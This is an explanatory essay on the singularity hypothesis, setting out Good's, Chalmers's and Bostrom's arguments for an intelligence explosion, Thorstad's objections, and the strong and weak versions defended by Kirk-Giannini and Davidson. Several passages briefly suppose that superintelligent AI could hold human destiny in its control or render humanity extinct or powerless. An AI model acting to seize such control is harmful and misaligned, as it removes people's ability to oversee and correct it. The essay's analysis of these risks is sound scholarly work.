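# The singularity hypothesis: strong and weak versions, and whether AI risk depends on rapid self-improvement

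## What the singularity hypothesis claims, and how its strong and weak versions differ

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that AI systems able to improve AI will bring a rapid rise in machine intelligence, and with it a break in human history. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. If each round makes the next one quicker or larger, AI progress accelerates steeply in what writers on the subject call an intelligence explosion. Most of them take the end point to be superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

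The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, later brought the idea to a wide public, and the philosophers David Chalmers (in 2010) and Bostrom (in 2014) defended it at length. The idea has also influenced effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a detailed critique, the philosopher Thorstad names it as one cause of the movement's shift in funding from global health and development towards preventing catastrophes, such as one that self-improving AI might cause.

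According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, people have used "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and related terms with overlapping and shifting meanings. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process. The distinction matters because a person can accept the mechanism and doubt the process. AI systems may well help to build their successors without ever causing an intelligence explosion.

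### Good's argument

Good was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many writers date it to 1965) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. The argument that made the essay famous takes only a few lines and is spelled out below.

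1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Since it can design a better machine than humans can, it can design a machine better than itself.
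5. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to every machine after that. The result is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Chalmers (2010) added the fourth step in *The Singularity* as a gloss on Good's argument, which goes straight from the third step to the fifth. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit this condition.

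The first turn of the loop is hard to fault. If humans designed a machine that outdoes every human at machine design, then it can improve on their work, provided there is room for improvement. Every later turn also requires that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer and that there is always a better design to find. Even then, the argument shows only that each machine will be more intelligent than the last, not by how much. If the second machine is 10% more intelligent than the first, the third 5% more intelligent than the second, and the gain keeps halving, intelligence rises forever but never gets more than about 22% above its starting point. This series satisfies all of Good's premises without leaving human intelligence far behind. The argument also doesn't establish how long each step takes, which might be a week or a decade. An explosion therefore depends on further assumptions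 about the size and timing of the steps, and the strong and weak versions of the hypothesis disagree about those assumptions.

Chalmers restated the argument more carefully. He called a machine at least as intelligent as an average human "AI", one more intelligent than the most intelligent human "AI+", and one far beyond human level "AI++", or superintelligence. He then argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to stop. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would be reasonable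 for the last step.

These limits are loose enough that Chalmers's conclusion would be true even if superintelligence appeared thirty years after the first machine more intelligent than any human, though many people would hesitate to call that an explosion.

### Two other meanings of "singularity"

Vinge and Kurzweil used the word "singularity" for something other than Good's loop of self-improvement. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He characterised the event by a limit on prediction, because present models of reality are not good enough to foresee anything beyond it. He overlaps with Good in also expecting superhuman intelligence to speed up progress and create still more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale, in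 a passage that the blog Afflictor reproduces. But the limit on prediction could arrive with a single superhuman system that never improved itself. Kurzweil's singularity rests on the history of technology as a whole. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), summarise the reasoning as an extrapolation of trend curves in computing and economics, in which technology has long been accelerating, will continue to accelerate for some decades, and around 2045 will bring a change large enough to transform bodies, minds and societies. Kurzweil expects humans to be part of this change, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) records his forecast that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. Someone could reject Kurzweil's curves and still find Good's loop convincing, since the loop requires only machines that are good at designing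 machines, not a long-run trend.

### A quantity, accelerating growth, and a break in history

Accounts of the singularity vary, but Eden and colleagues found two features common to all of them, acceleration and discontinuity. Drawing on their work, Thorstad identifies three components of a singularity hypothesis: a quantity, the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

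Authors differ on which quantity grows. Eden and colleagues list several, including computations per second for a fixed sum of money, the total output of goods and services, and the density of energy flow in a system. Writers who follow Good choose the general intelligence of artificial agents. That choice assumes that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that it can be compared across humans and machines on a common scale. Chalmers makes both assumptions openly. Thorstad notes that several writers doubt them, but he grants them for the sake of argument because his objection is to the claims about growth.

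The break in history is the vaguest of the three. Eden and colleagues report estimates of its length ranging from a few hours to years. Thorstad takes it to be the point after which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. The possibilities range from the hopeful one, in which machines become capable enough to copy living humans into digital form, to one in which they can make humanity extinct, powerless or irrelevant at will.

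That leaves growth, the component on which most of the dispute turns. Four kinds of curve come up again and again.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so the amount added keeps rising. Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years, whereas a quantity that doubles every two years takes about twenty, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

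Hyperbolic growth is another matter. Here the percentage rate itself rises in proportion to the level already reached, and the curve heads for infinity at a finite date. The simplest example, for a quantity that starts at 1 and has its end date T years away, is

I(t) = T / (T − t).

The quantity has doubled by halfway to the end date. It reaches ten times its starting value when a tenth of the time remains, and a thousand times that value when a thousandth remains. If the end date is twenty years off, that last point comes about a week before the end.

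Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off as it nears a ceiling. The table gives values for one example of each of the four curves, all starting at 1. The linear curve adds 1 a year, the exponential curve doubles every two years, and the hyperbola approaches infinity as year 20 nears. The logistic curve starts at almost the same pace as the exponential one but has a ceiling of 100.

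| Curve | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 18 | Year 19.8 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11 | 16 | 19 | 20.8 | 31 |
| Exponential | 32 | 181 | 512 | 955 | 32,768 |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | no value |
| Logistic | 24 | 65 | 84 | 91 | 99.7 |

At year 10, the hyperbola would look the least impressive of the four curves. It stays below the exponential curve until about a week before its end date, then passes all the others. Early data are therefore a poor guide to which curve progress is following. Slow progress does not rule out a hyperbola, and fast progress may be the steep part of a logistic curve.

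Whether exponential growth counts as accelerating depends on how one measures growth. In absolute terms, a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3, and an exponential curve accelerates because its steps get larger. In relative terms, a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4, and the same curve grows at a constant rate. Hyperbolic growth accelerates on both measures. Thorstad says it is the most common model of an intelligence explosion, and he illustrates it with a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that some curves eventually grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity in a finite time.

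In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described one way that hyperbolic growth could arise, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a compact version in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time an infinite number of doublings has taken place. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because on his definitions a machine that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. He then combines the two. If each round also makes the machine 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level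 within the four years.

If intelligence rises 10% a round in this joint explosion, a thousandfold rise takes 73 rounds, and the 73rd would have to finish about a hundredth of a trillionth of a second before the end of the fourth year. No physical process of design and manufacture is that fast. Chalmers concedes that the laws of physics forbid infinite speed and intelligence, but he argues that both might reach the limits of what is physically possible, which appear to lie far above the human brain. Some writers keep the strict mathematical sense, in which a singularity is a quantity that becomes infinite in finite time. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) starts from this definition and examines which measurable conditions would permit or exclude such growth. Chalmers prefers what he calls the core sense of the word, an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether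 or not any quantity becomes infinite.

### The strong version

Thorstad's formulation of the hypothesis is a good statement of the strong version, partly because he set out to pin down exactly what he was attacking. The general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents grows at an accelerating rate. The growth is exponential or hyperbolic, and it lasts for a sustained period. It continues until a fundamental discontinuity in human history, at which point artificial agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans have human destiny firmly in their control. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

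Defenders of the hypothesis have set high thresholds for "far more intelligent". Chalmers's AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two researchers on general AI whom Thorstad quotes, set their minimum at a general intelligence a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Neither threshold specifies what researchers should measure, although Loosemore and Goertzel's assumes a scale on which "a thousand times as intelligent" has a definite meaning. Chalmers's requires only a gap comparable to one that everybody recognises.

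Thorstad's own wording gives no timescale beyond "quickly", but the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper characterizes the hypothesis as one in which AI becomes many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human within years, or months, at most.

The definition requires growth to be sustained, and Thorstad uses world population to show why this matters. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, hyperbolically on some models, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A defender of the strong version therefore has to show both that machine intelligence is growing (or will grow) at an accelerating rate and that it will keep doing so across several orders of magnitude. Evidence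 for the first claim is not evidence for the second. Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow, including that good ideas become harder to find.

Some of the people critics place in the strong camp may not fit it on every count. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn. This definition shares the strong version's mechanism and endpoint, but it doesn't require growth to accelerate throughout, and the time limits he had set earlier ran to decades.

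### The weak version

The distinction between a strong and a weak version comes from *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They take the general hypothesis to be that a period of rapid technological progress follows once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They defend both versions, the weak one with more confidence. Announcing the paper in July 2025, Kirk-Giannini (2025) said that there are more good arguments for the hypothesis, and fewer good ones against it, than many philosophers assume.

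On the weak version, self-improvement brings a large gain in capability within a short time, large enough to matter for safety. Growth need not keep accelerating. It may level off well before machines are a thousand times as intelligent as people, and nothing has to approach infinity. The abstract of a philosophical talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, expresses the same thought: the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what foundation models can do, and by enough to matter for safety. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as those behind today's chatbots.)

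Suppose the speed explosion runs for ten rounds and then stops because some part of the process can go no faster. After just under four years, the machine is about a thousand times as fast as it was and, at 10% a round, 2.6 times as intelligent. This fails Loosemore and Goertzel's standard, since 2.6 is far below a hundred. But a research staff that does in a day what used to take it almost three years, and does it better, is a very large change for any society to absorb in four years. Logistic growth can also produce a large change before it levels off. If the projection holds, world population will have grown almost sevenfold between 1900 and 2100. Thorstad calls the eventual effect on total population relatively modest, which is fair if the comparison is with infinity. But a sevenfold increase in AI capability over a couple of years, on some sensible measure, would be hard to call modest.

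Forethought's estimates fall in this middle region. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an explosion driven by better software alone, running on existing chips, so building factories need not slow it down. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a 20% chance that such an explosion compresses more than ten years of AI progress into a short period. They expect it to be substantial but bounded. Ten years of progress at one doubling every two years is a factor of 32. The doubling time is Thorstad's illustrative figure, not a measurement of AI, but growth of roughly that size would be far too little for the strong version and still a very large change in a short time.

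The weak version also requires fewer assumptions about intelligence, since it can be true even if mice, humans and machines can't be placed on a single scale. It requires only that AI systems become much better at particular tasks that affect safety, such as breaking into computer systems or doing scientific research, faster than institutions can adjust.

The weak version is hard to refute because "large", "short" and "safety-relevant" have no agreed values. If help from AI systems made AI research 50% faster for a year, that probably wouldn't make the weak version true, but the definition doesn't settle the question. The claim becomes more specific when someone attaches numbers to it, as Davidson and Houlden do.

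### Ordinary progress

A third possibility is that AI reaches and then passes human ability without self-improvement speeding up progress much. Progress comes mostly from human researchers, investment, data and computing power, and its pace stays roughly what those inputs allow. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, holds a similar view. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy stresses that Walsh does not expect AI to fall short of superhuman intelligence and doubts only that reaching it leads to runaway growth. A panel of the main American association of AI researchers took a similar view. It was optimistic about specific advances but highly sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

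Ordinary progress can be fast and can include some feedback. AI systems can already help with parts of the work that makes them better, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* lists code, optimisation, the use of hardware and the curation of data. Earlier tools such as compilers and search engines helped too. If this help outweighs the growing difficulty of the research by a wide margin, even for a short time, progress has turned into the weak version. If it only keeps a steady trend steady, progress is still ordinary, even though it might not look that way to someone watching the AI systems work.

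The table compares the three cases. Any world where the strong version is true also contains a large gain in a short time, so the middle column describes a world where only the weak version holds.

| | Strong version | Weak version only | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | The general intelligence of AI systems | AI capabilities, above all those that matter for safety | AI capabilities |
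| How fast | At an accelerating rate, exponential or hyperbolic | Much faster than before for a while, on no particular curve | At a pace that human research, money and computing power allow, which may be brisk |
| For how long | Through many rounds of self-improvement, until machines have left humans far behind; years or months at most | A short time, after which growth may level off | Years or decades, with no natural end |
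| How far | A hundred to a thousand times human intelligence, or a gap like that between mouse and genius | Far enough to change what is safe; no fixed multiple | To human ability and past it, perhaps in time a long way past |
| What causes it | Recursive self-improvement that outruns every obstacle for several orders of magnitude | Recursive self-improvement that outruns the obstacles for some rounds | Mainly human researchers and growing inputs; AI helps without changing the pace much |
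| Usual takeoff label | Fast or moderate | Moderate, possibly fast | Slow |

### Fast, moderate and slow takeoff

The labels in the last row come from a related debate about "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Thorstad reports that Bostrom argued a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses "fast" in much the same way, for dramatic gains over days or even hours. It gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that improves as much every day as OpenAI's language models did from GPT-3 to GPT-4. CeSIA says the advantage of a slow takeoff is that people can find and correct faults in their safety methods before AI becomes much more powerful.

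Takeoff labels measure only duration, not the shape of the growth curve or its cause, so they fit the three cases only roughly. Bostrom's "moderate" is the most awkward, because it covers both a hyperbola that ends in eighteen months and an eighteen-month burst that levels off at a tenth of the height. Two people who agree that takeoff will be "moderate" may therefore disagree about how far growth will go and what will cause it. The weak version also permits growth to stop short of superintelligence, in which case there is no takeoff in Bostrom's sense. Chalmers's stated time limits allow decades for each of the last two steps, so they would permit what Bostrom calls a slow takeoff, although the cause Chalmers has in mind is recursive self-improvement.

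### Why the disputants talk past each other

Most published criticism targets the strong version, though readers often take it to refute more than that. Thorstad defines his target as a sustained rise across orders of magnitude. He distinguishes this from a family of weaker economic claims that he thinks merit serious consideration, and grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. His central worry is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, but he says this may pose no severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The weak version may need no more progress than that. Whether it does depends on how far AI can advance before the growing difficulty of research offsets the help AI gives, which has to be measured.

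Even if machine intelligence will not explode, it doesn't follow that self-improvement will have no dramatic effect. Nor would the lack of a dramatic effect mean that machines will not surpass people in the foreseeable future, though both inferences are easy to make. If the strong version is false, the weak version may still be true, and superhuman machines could arrive either that way or through ordinary progress. Walsh, for example, rejects runaway growth but allows for superhuman AI.

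Defenders can make the opposite mistake. A year in which AI systems visibly speed up AI research is evidence that the loop exists, but only weak evidence about whether it will run for seven rounds or seventy. Someone who concludes from such a year that machines will surpass us as far as we surpass mice still has to show that the loop will run long enough. Retreating from the strong version to the weak one can also look like a way to dodge objections. That criticism would be fair if the weak version had no important consequences, but Kirk-Giannini and Davidson say that it has them and is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one.

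## Philosophical arguments for and against the hypothesis

Good's argument leaves open how large each round of self-improvement is and how long it takes. Chalmers tried to fill this gap with a premise about how design ability grows with intelligence, and Bostrom with an equation for the rate of progress. Thorstad thinks both attempts fail and adds five general reasons to expect growth to slow. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply that such objections are much less compelling against the weak version than against the strong one. They seem to be right about most of the five, though for different reasons in each case.

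### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers argues from the premises that there will be AI of at least human level, that AI will lead to AI+ (a machine more intelligent than any human), and that AI+ will lead to AI++, or superintelligence. He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and if engineers can emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the result is AI by definition. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. An opponent can deny that the brain is a machine, or hold that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Thorstad grants the first premise for the sake of argument.

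Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since there is no obvious way to improve the process so that it produces more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same problem, because past a certain point a better emulation is just a more faithful copy of the same brain. Machine learning is a better candidate, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so premise 2 looks more plausible now than when Chalmers wrote.

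The explosion comes from premise 3. Chalmers needs every system from the first AI+ onward to be able to build a successor that exceeds it by at least the margin by which the first AI+ exceeds its maker. He relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and the gains never shrink. The thesis rules out a series in which each gain is half the last and intelligence soon levels off.

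Chalmers's proportionality thesis has to hold only long enough to reach AI++, and he is willing to restrict it to one kind of system and a limited number of rounds. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, reaching it takes 49 rounds of 10% improvement, so the thesis must still hold for dozens of consecutive generations, each designed by the one before. Doubling takes only eight rounds, so a weak version of the singularity hypothesis that required no more than a doubling could be true even if the thesis failed fairly early.

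Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need the notion of intelligence. It needs some capacity that can increase itself, such as programming ability, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. That capacity must also correlate with abilities people care about, such as doing science or waging war. An opponent could object that no capacity amplifies itself for long, that the ones that do have little to do with anything important, or that people and machines will not use the capacity they have. Chalmers thinks the last of these is the most likely reason an explosion would not happen, either because motivation is lacking or because of a deliberate effort to prevent it.

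### The Turing example

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to the proportionality thesis, but he answers it in a few sentences. He suggests that a 10% gain in the relevant capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. As evidence, he cites the relatively small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human, which he says made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

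Thorstad objects that one observation from the earliest days of computing can't show that returns will hold up through a long process of self-improvement. Sceptics can accept that the thesis was true at some point in the history of AI, since they deny only that it will stay true. Chalmers's example also comes from an unusually favourable time, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries or run short of resources.

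Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, in which case more intelligence need not bring proportionately more design ability. Chalmers could respond by replacing intelligence with design ability throughout, as his more general version of the argument permits. But the example would then have to show that a small advantage in Turing's design ability produced a large advantage in the design ability of his machines. It isn't obvious that those machines could design anything, or that Turing's advantage was small, since his achievements are evidence that it was large. This change also wouldn't answer the objection that the example is a single early case.

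Chalmers mentions in passing that even if returns diminish, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. This fallback argument is close to the weak version, which Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defended under that name fifteen years later, and it doesn't depend on Turing.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's account, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses two quantities. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one more unit. The rate of progress is one divided by the other:

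dI/dt = O / R,

where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. What kind of growth this gives depends on how O and R change as I rises.

If the system does its own design work, and its optimization power O is proportional to its intelligence I, then O = cI for some constant c. If recalcitrance R is also constant, then dI/dt = (c/R) × I. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, though the growth may be slow.

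Now suppose instead that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I. Then dI/dt = cI². Dividing by I² and integrating from a starting level of 1 gives

I(t) = 1 / (1 − ct),

which becomes infinite when t = 1/c. This is a hyperbola, and it arises because greater intelligence helps twice over, by supplying more effort and by making each unit of effort go further.

Bostrom's figures, as Thorstad reports them (a doubling in 7.5 months and infinity at 18), don't fit a plain hyperbola, which would double at 9 months if it ended at 18. They do fit a model in which human researchers keep working at a constant rate and the system's own effort comes on top. With the human contribution set at 1, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI(1 + I). If human effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, the solution is

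I(t) = 1 / (2^(1 − t/18) − 1),

with t in months. It doubles at about 7.5 months, passes a thousand at 17.97 and becomes infinite at 18. The 18-month doubling time and the 18-month end date coincide because the system starts out contributing exactly as much as the humans do.

All this depends on the assumption that R = 1/I, which Bostrom defends by appealing to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that a roughly constant design effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, through better chips and software combined. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit must be falling in inverse proportion to the capacity already reached.

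Thorstad replies that Bostrom misreads the history in two ways. Doubling hardware capacity does not double intelligence, and the effort behind the doublings was far from constant. Economists estimate that the research needed for each one rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, which on Bostrom's own model would not support even exponential growth.

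The eighteenfold rise in effort is a weaker objection than it looks, because it is a rise in effort per doubling of capacity, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per additional unit. At one doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014. If effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, effort per additional unit still fell by a factor of about 165,000. Recalcitrance would then have fallen roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I, where I is capacity, and a system whose own effort kept pace with its capacity would still approach infinite capacity in finite time.

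Thorstad's case therefore rests on his other point, that hardware capacity isn't intelligence. If intelligence rises by only one unit each time capacity doubles, the same history does show recalcitrance rising eighteenfold, and growth is slower than exponential. Deciding which reading is right requires knowing how much more design work a system can do when its hardware doubles, which transistor counts don't measure.

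Bostrom also lists concrete ways in which recalcitrance might be low. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it runs faster, train a system on a much larger library, or give it better hardware. Thorstad finds these suggestions plausible and agrees that the first improvements to a new technology may come quickly, but he sees no reason to think they would continue all the way to superintelligence. He points out that humanity has had the Library of Congress for some time and has made only limited progress with it. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that a system might improve itself rapidly once its general reasoning reached a certain level. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions restate the hypothesis without giving evidence for it. His concession about early improvements still matters, because the weak version predicts a short period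 of rapid gains that then slows.

### The burden of proof and the long record of growth

The first of Thorstad's five reasons is that the strong version's claims about growth are extraordinary, meaning that they start with a low probability. Defenders therefore need to do more than show that such growth is possible or offer a few suggestive considerations. Someone who starts by giving the hypothesis a one-in-a-thousand chance needs evidence that is about a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false to reach even odds.

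A commenter on the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper questioned the low starting point. Citing a 2020 analysis by David Roodman, the commenter argued that hyperbolic growth is one of the more robust patterns in world history and that expecting it to continue is not extraordinary. The commenter conceded that this wouldn't by itself imply an explosion in machine intelligence, but thought a very large rise in intelligence would be unsurprising in a world whose economy was growing that way. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a similar finding by the economist Michael Kremer, who concluded in 1993 that the percentage growth rate of the population over the last million years had been roughly proportional to its size, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

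Thorstad sets aside economic claims of this kind as weaker than the hypothesis he is attacking. Online replies defending his paper go further and distinguish a jump to a higher growth rate from a growth rate that keeps rising. According to these replies, history contains a few transitions from slower to faster modes of growth but no acceleration within any mode, and the fastest growth that anyone has sustained for long is exponential. One commenter answered that a series of transitions to ever faster growth is acceleration when viewed over a long enough period.

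Stepwise growth and smooth hyperbolic growth both fit much of the historical record, but they suggest different futures. If the growth rate has risen in steps, the precedent is for one more step to a higher rate that then stays constant, and a large enough step would make the weak version true. A smooth hyperbola would support the strong version too, but population, which is part of the evidence for a hyperbola, has been moving away from a hyperbolic path for decades.

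The weak version has a lighter burden of proof because it claims less. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson accept that burden, and devote about half of their paper to evidence on growth in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for strong growth.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. You catch the easy fish first, and those that remain are warier and live deeper. His examples include drug development, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

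AI researchers would escape only part of the decline in research productivity. One cause is the amount of existing knowledge that researchers have to master, and machines are good at mastering it. But the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them, and small losses in productivity compound. If each round of improvement takes 5% more effort than the last, a round takes 1.6 times as much effort after ten rounds as it did at the start. After 73 rounds, the number needed for a thousandfold gain at 10% a round, it takes 35 times as much.

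The best reply accepts all of this but adds that the available research effort grows too. Suppose every doubling of capability takes 20% more work than the last but also doubles the amount of work the machines can do in a given time. Each doubling then takes 40% less time than the one before. The commenter who cited Roodman made this point against a blog post in which Thorstad inferred that the pace must steadily slow. The commenter also noted that Thorstad doesn't make this mistake in his paper. There he claims only that a fixed amount of research yields less over time, and he acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

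The objection therefore can't succeed without numbers for both difficulty and effort. If difficulty grows faster than effort from the start, there will be no burst of progress, and both the weak and strong versions fail. But the weak version needs effort to stay ahead of difficulty for only a few rounds, and Thorstad allows that research productivity may hold steady or even rise early in a field's history.

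### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process with many parts can speed up only as far as its slowest part allows, a point Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects such obstacles in software, where people have long been refining search algorithms and neural networks and may be nearing the best possible performance. He also expects them in hardware, which depends on mines, factories and power supplies that nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

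Thorstad's own example shows that bottlenecks are a greater problem for the strong version than for the weak one. A process can become a thousand times faster only if the part that can't be sped up takes no more than a thousandth of the original time, and defenders of the strong version have to make that plausible for AI research as a whole. A tenfold limit would still let researchers make a decade's progress in a year, which is ample for the weak version. Thorstad writes both that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth and that it is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports only the first claim. A bottleneck threatens the weak version only if it takes up a large share of the work from the outset. If half of AI research time is spent waiting for experiments, for example, faster thinking can at most double the pace.

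Thorstad argues that any path to better AI will eventually meet physical limits, and that growth will slow at least while people look for a way around them. His evidence is the slowing of Moore's law: denser circuits overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Chalmers had already conceded that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he thought foreseeable supplies of energy would last for many generations of AI+. He also saw little reason to believe that the human brain is close to any physical limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had reached that limit so recently. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers whether intelligence itself has an upper bound, and whether such a bound would rule out a singularity.

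A ceiling of either sort would refute the strong version only if it lay within a few orders of magnitude of human ability, and nobody knows where it lies. The weak version can be true even under a low ceiling, as long as the ceiling leaves room for one large gain. Thorstad's evidence also comes from chips, so we can infer little from it about how much software could improve on existing chips.

### Computing power, chess ratings and the choice of scale

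Thorstad's fifth reason for doubt is that machine intelligence has not grown exponentially, even though processing speed and memory have done so for decades. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power applied to the problem rose exponentially, while performance rose only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If linear gains in intelligence require exponential growth in computing power, exponential gains would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

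The chess evidence depends on the scale used. Researchers measure playing skill in Elo points, and Ord points out that an Elo rating is logarithmic. The underlying model assigns each player a strength, and the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. On the usual convention, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

If a chess program gains 400 rating points each decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, rising tenfold each decade. Ord complains of papers that describe progress in chess as linear when they could equally have called it exponential, though he doesn't name Thorstad. He thinks it's unclear which description is better.

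This removes chess and Go as evidence against exponential growth in ability, but it doesn't make them evidence for it. Thorstad, who prefers ratings to odds, and a defender who prefers odds must both justify their choice. The point about Elo also doesn't carry over directly to weather forecasts or oil reservoirs, which have their own measures, although whether growth is linear depends on the scale there too. Chalmers had already admitted in 2010 that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore insisted on measures that accord with intuition, but intuitions about intelligence may be too rough to distinguish a scale from its logarithm.

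A true mathematical singularity remains one on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But if a quantity merely grows faster than exponentially, its logarithm may not grow that fast.

Some measures can become infinite harmlessly. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. If a system's success rate at a task reaches 100%, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, but this means only that the system no longer makes mistakes at that task. He takes a similar view of the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's test, but the system might still lack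 creativity or the ability to go on learning.

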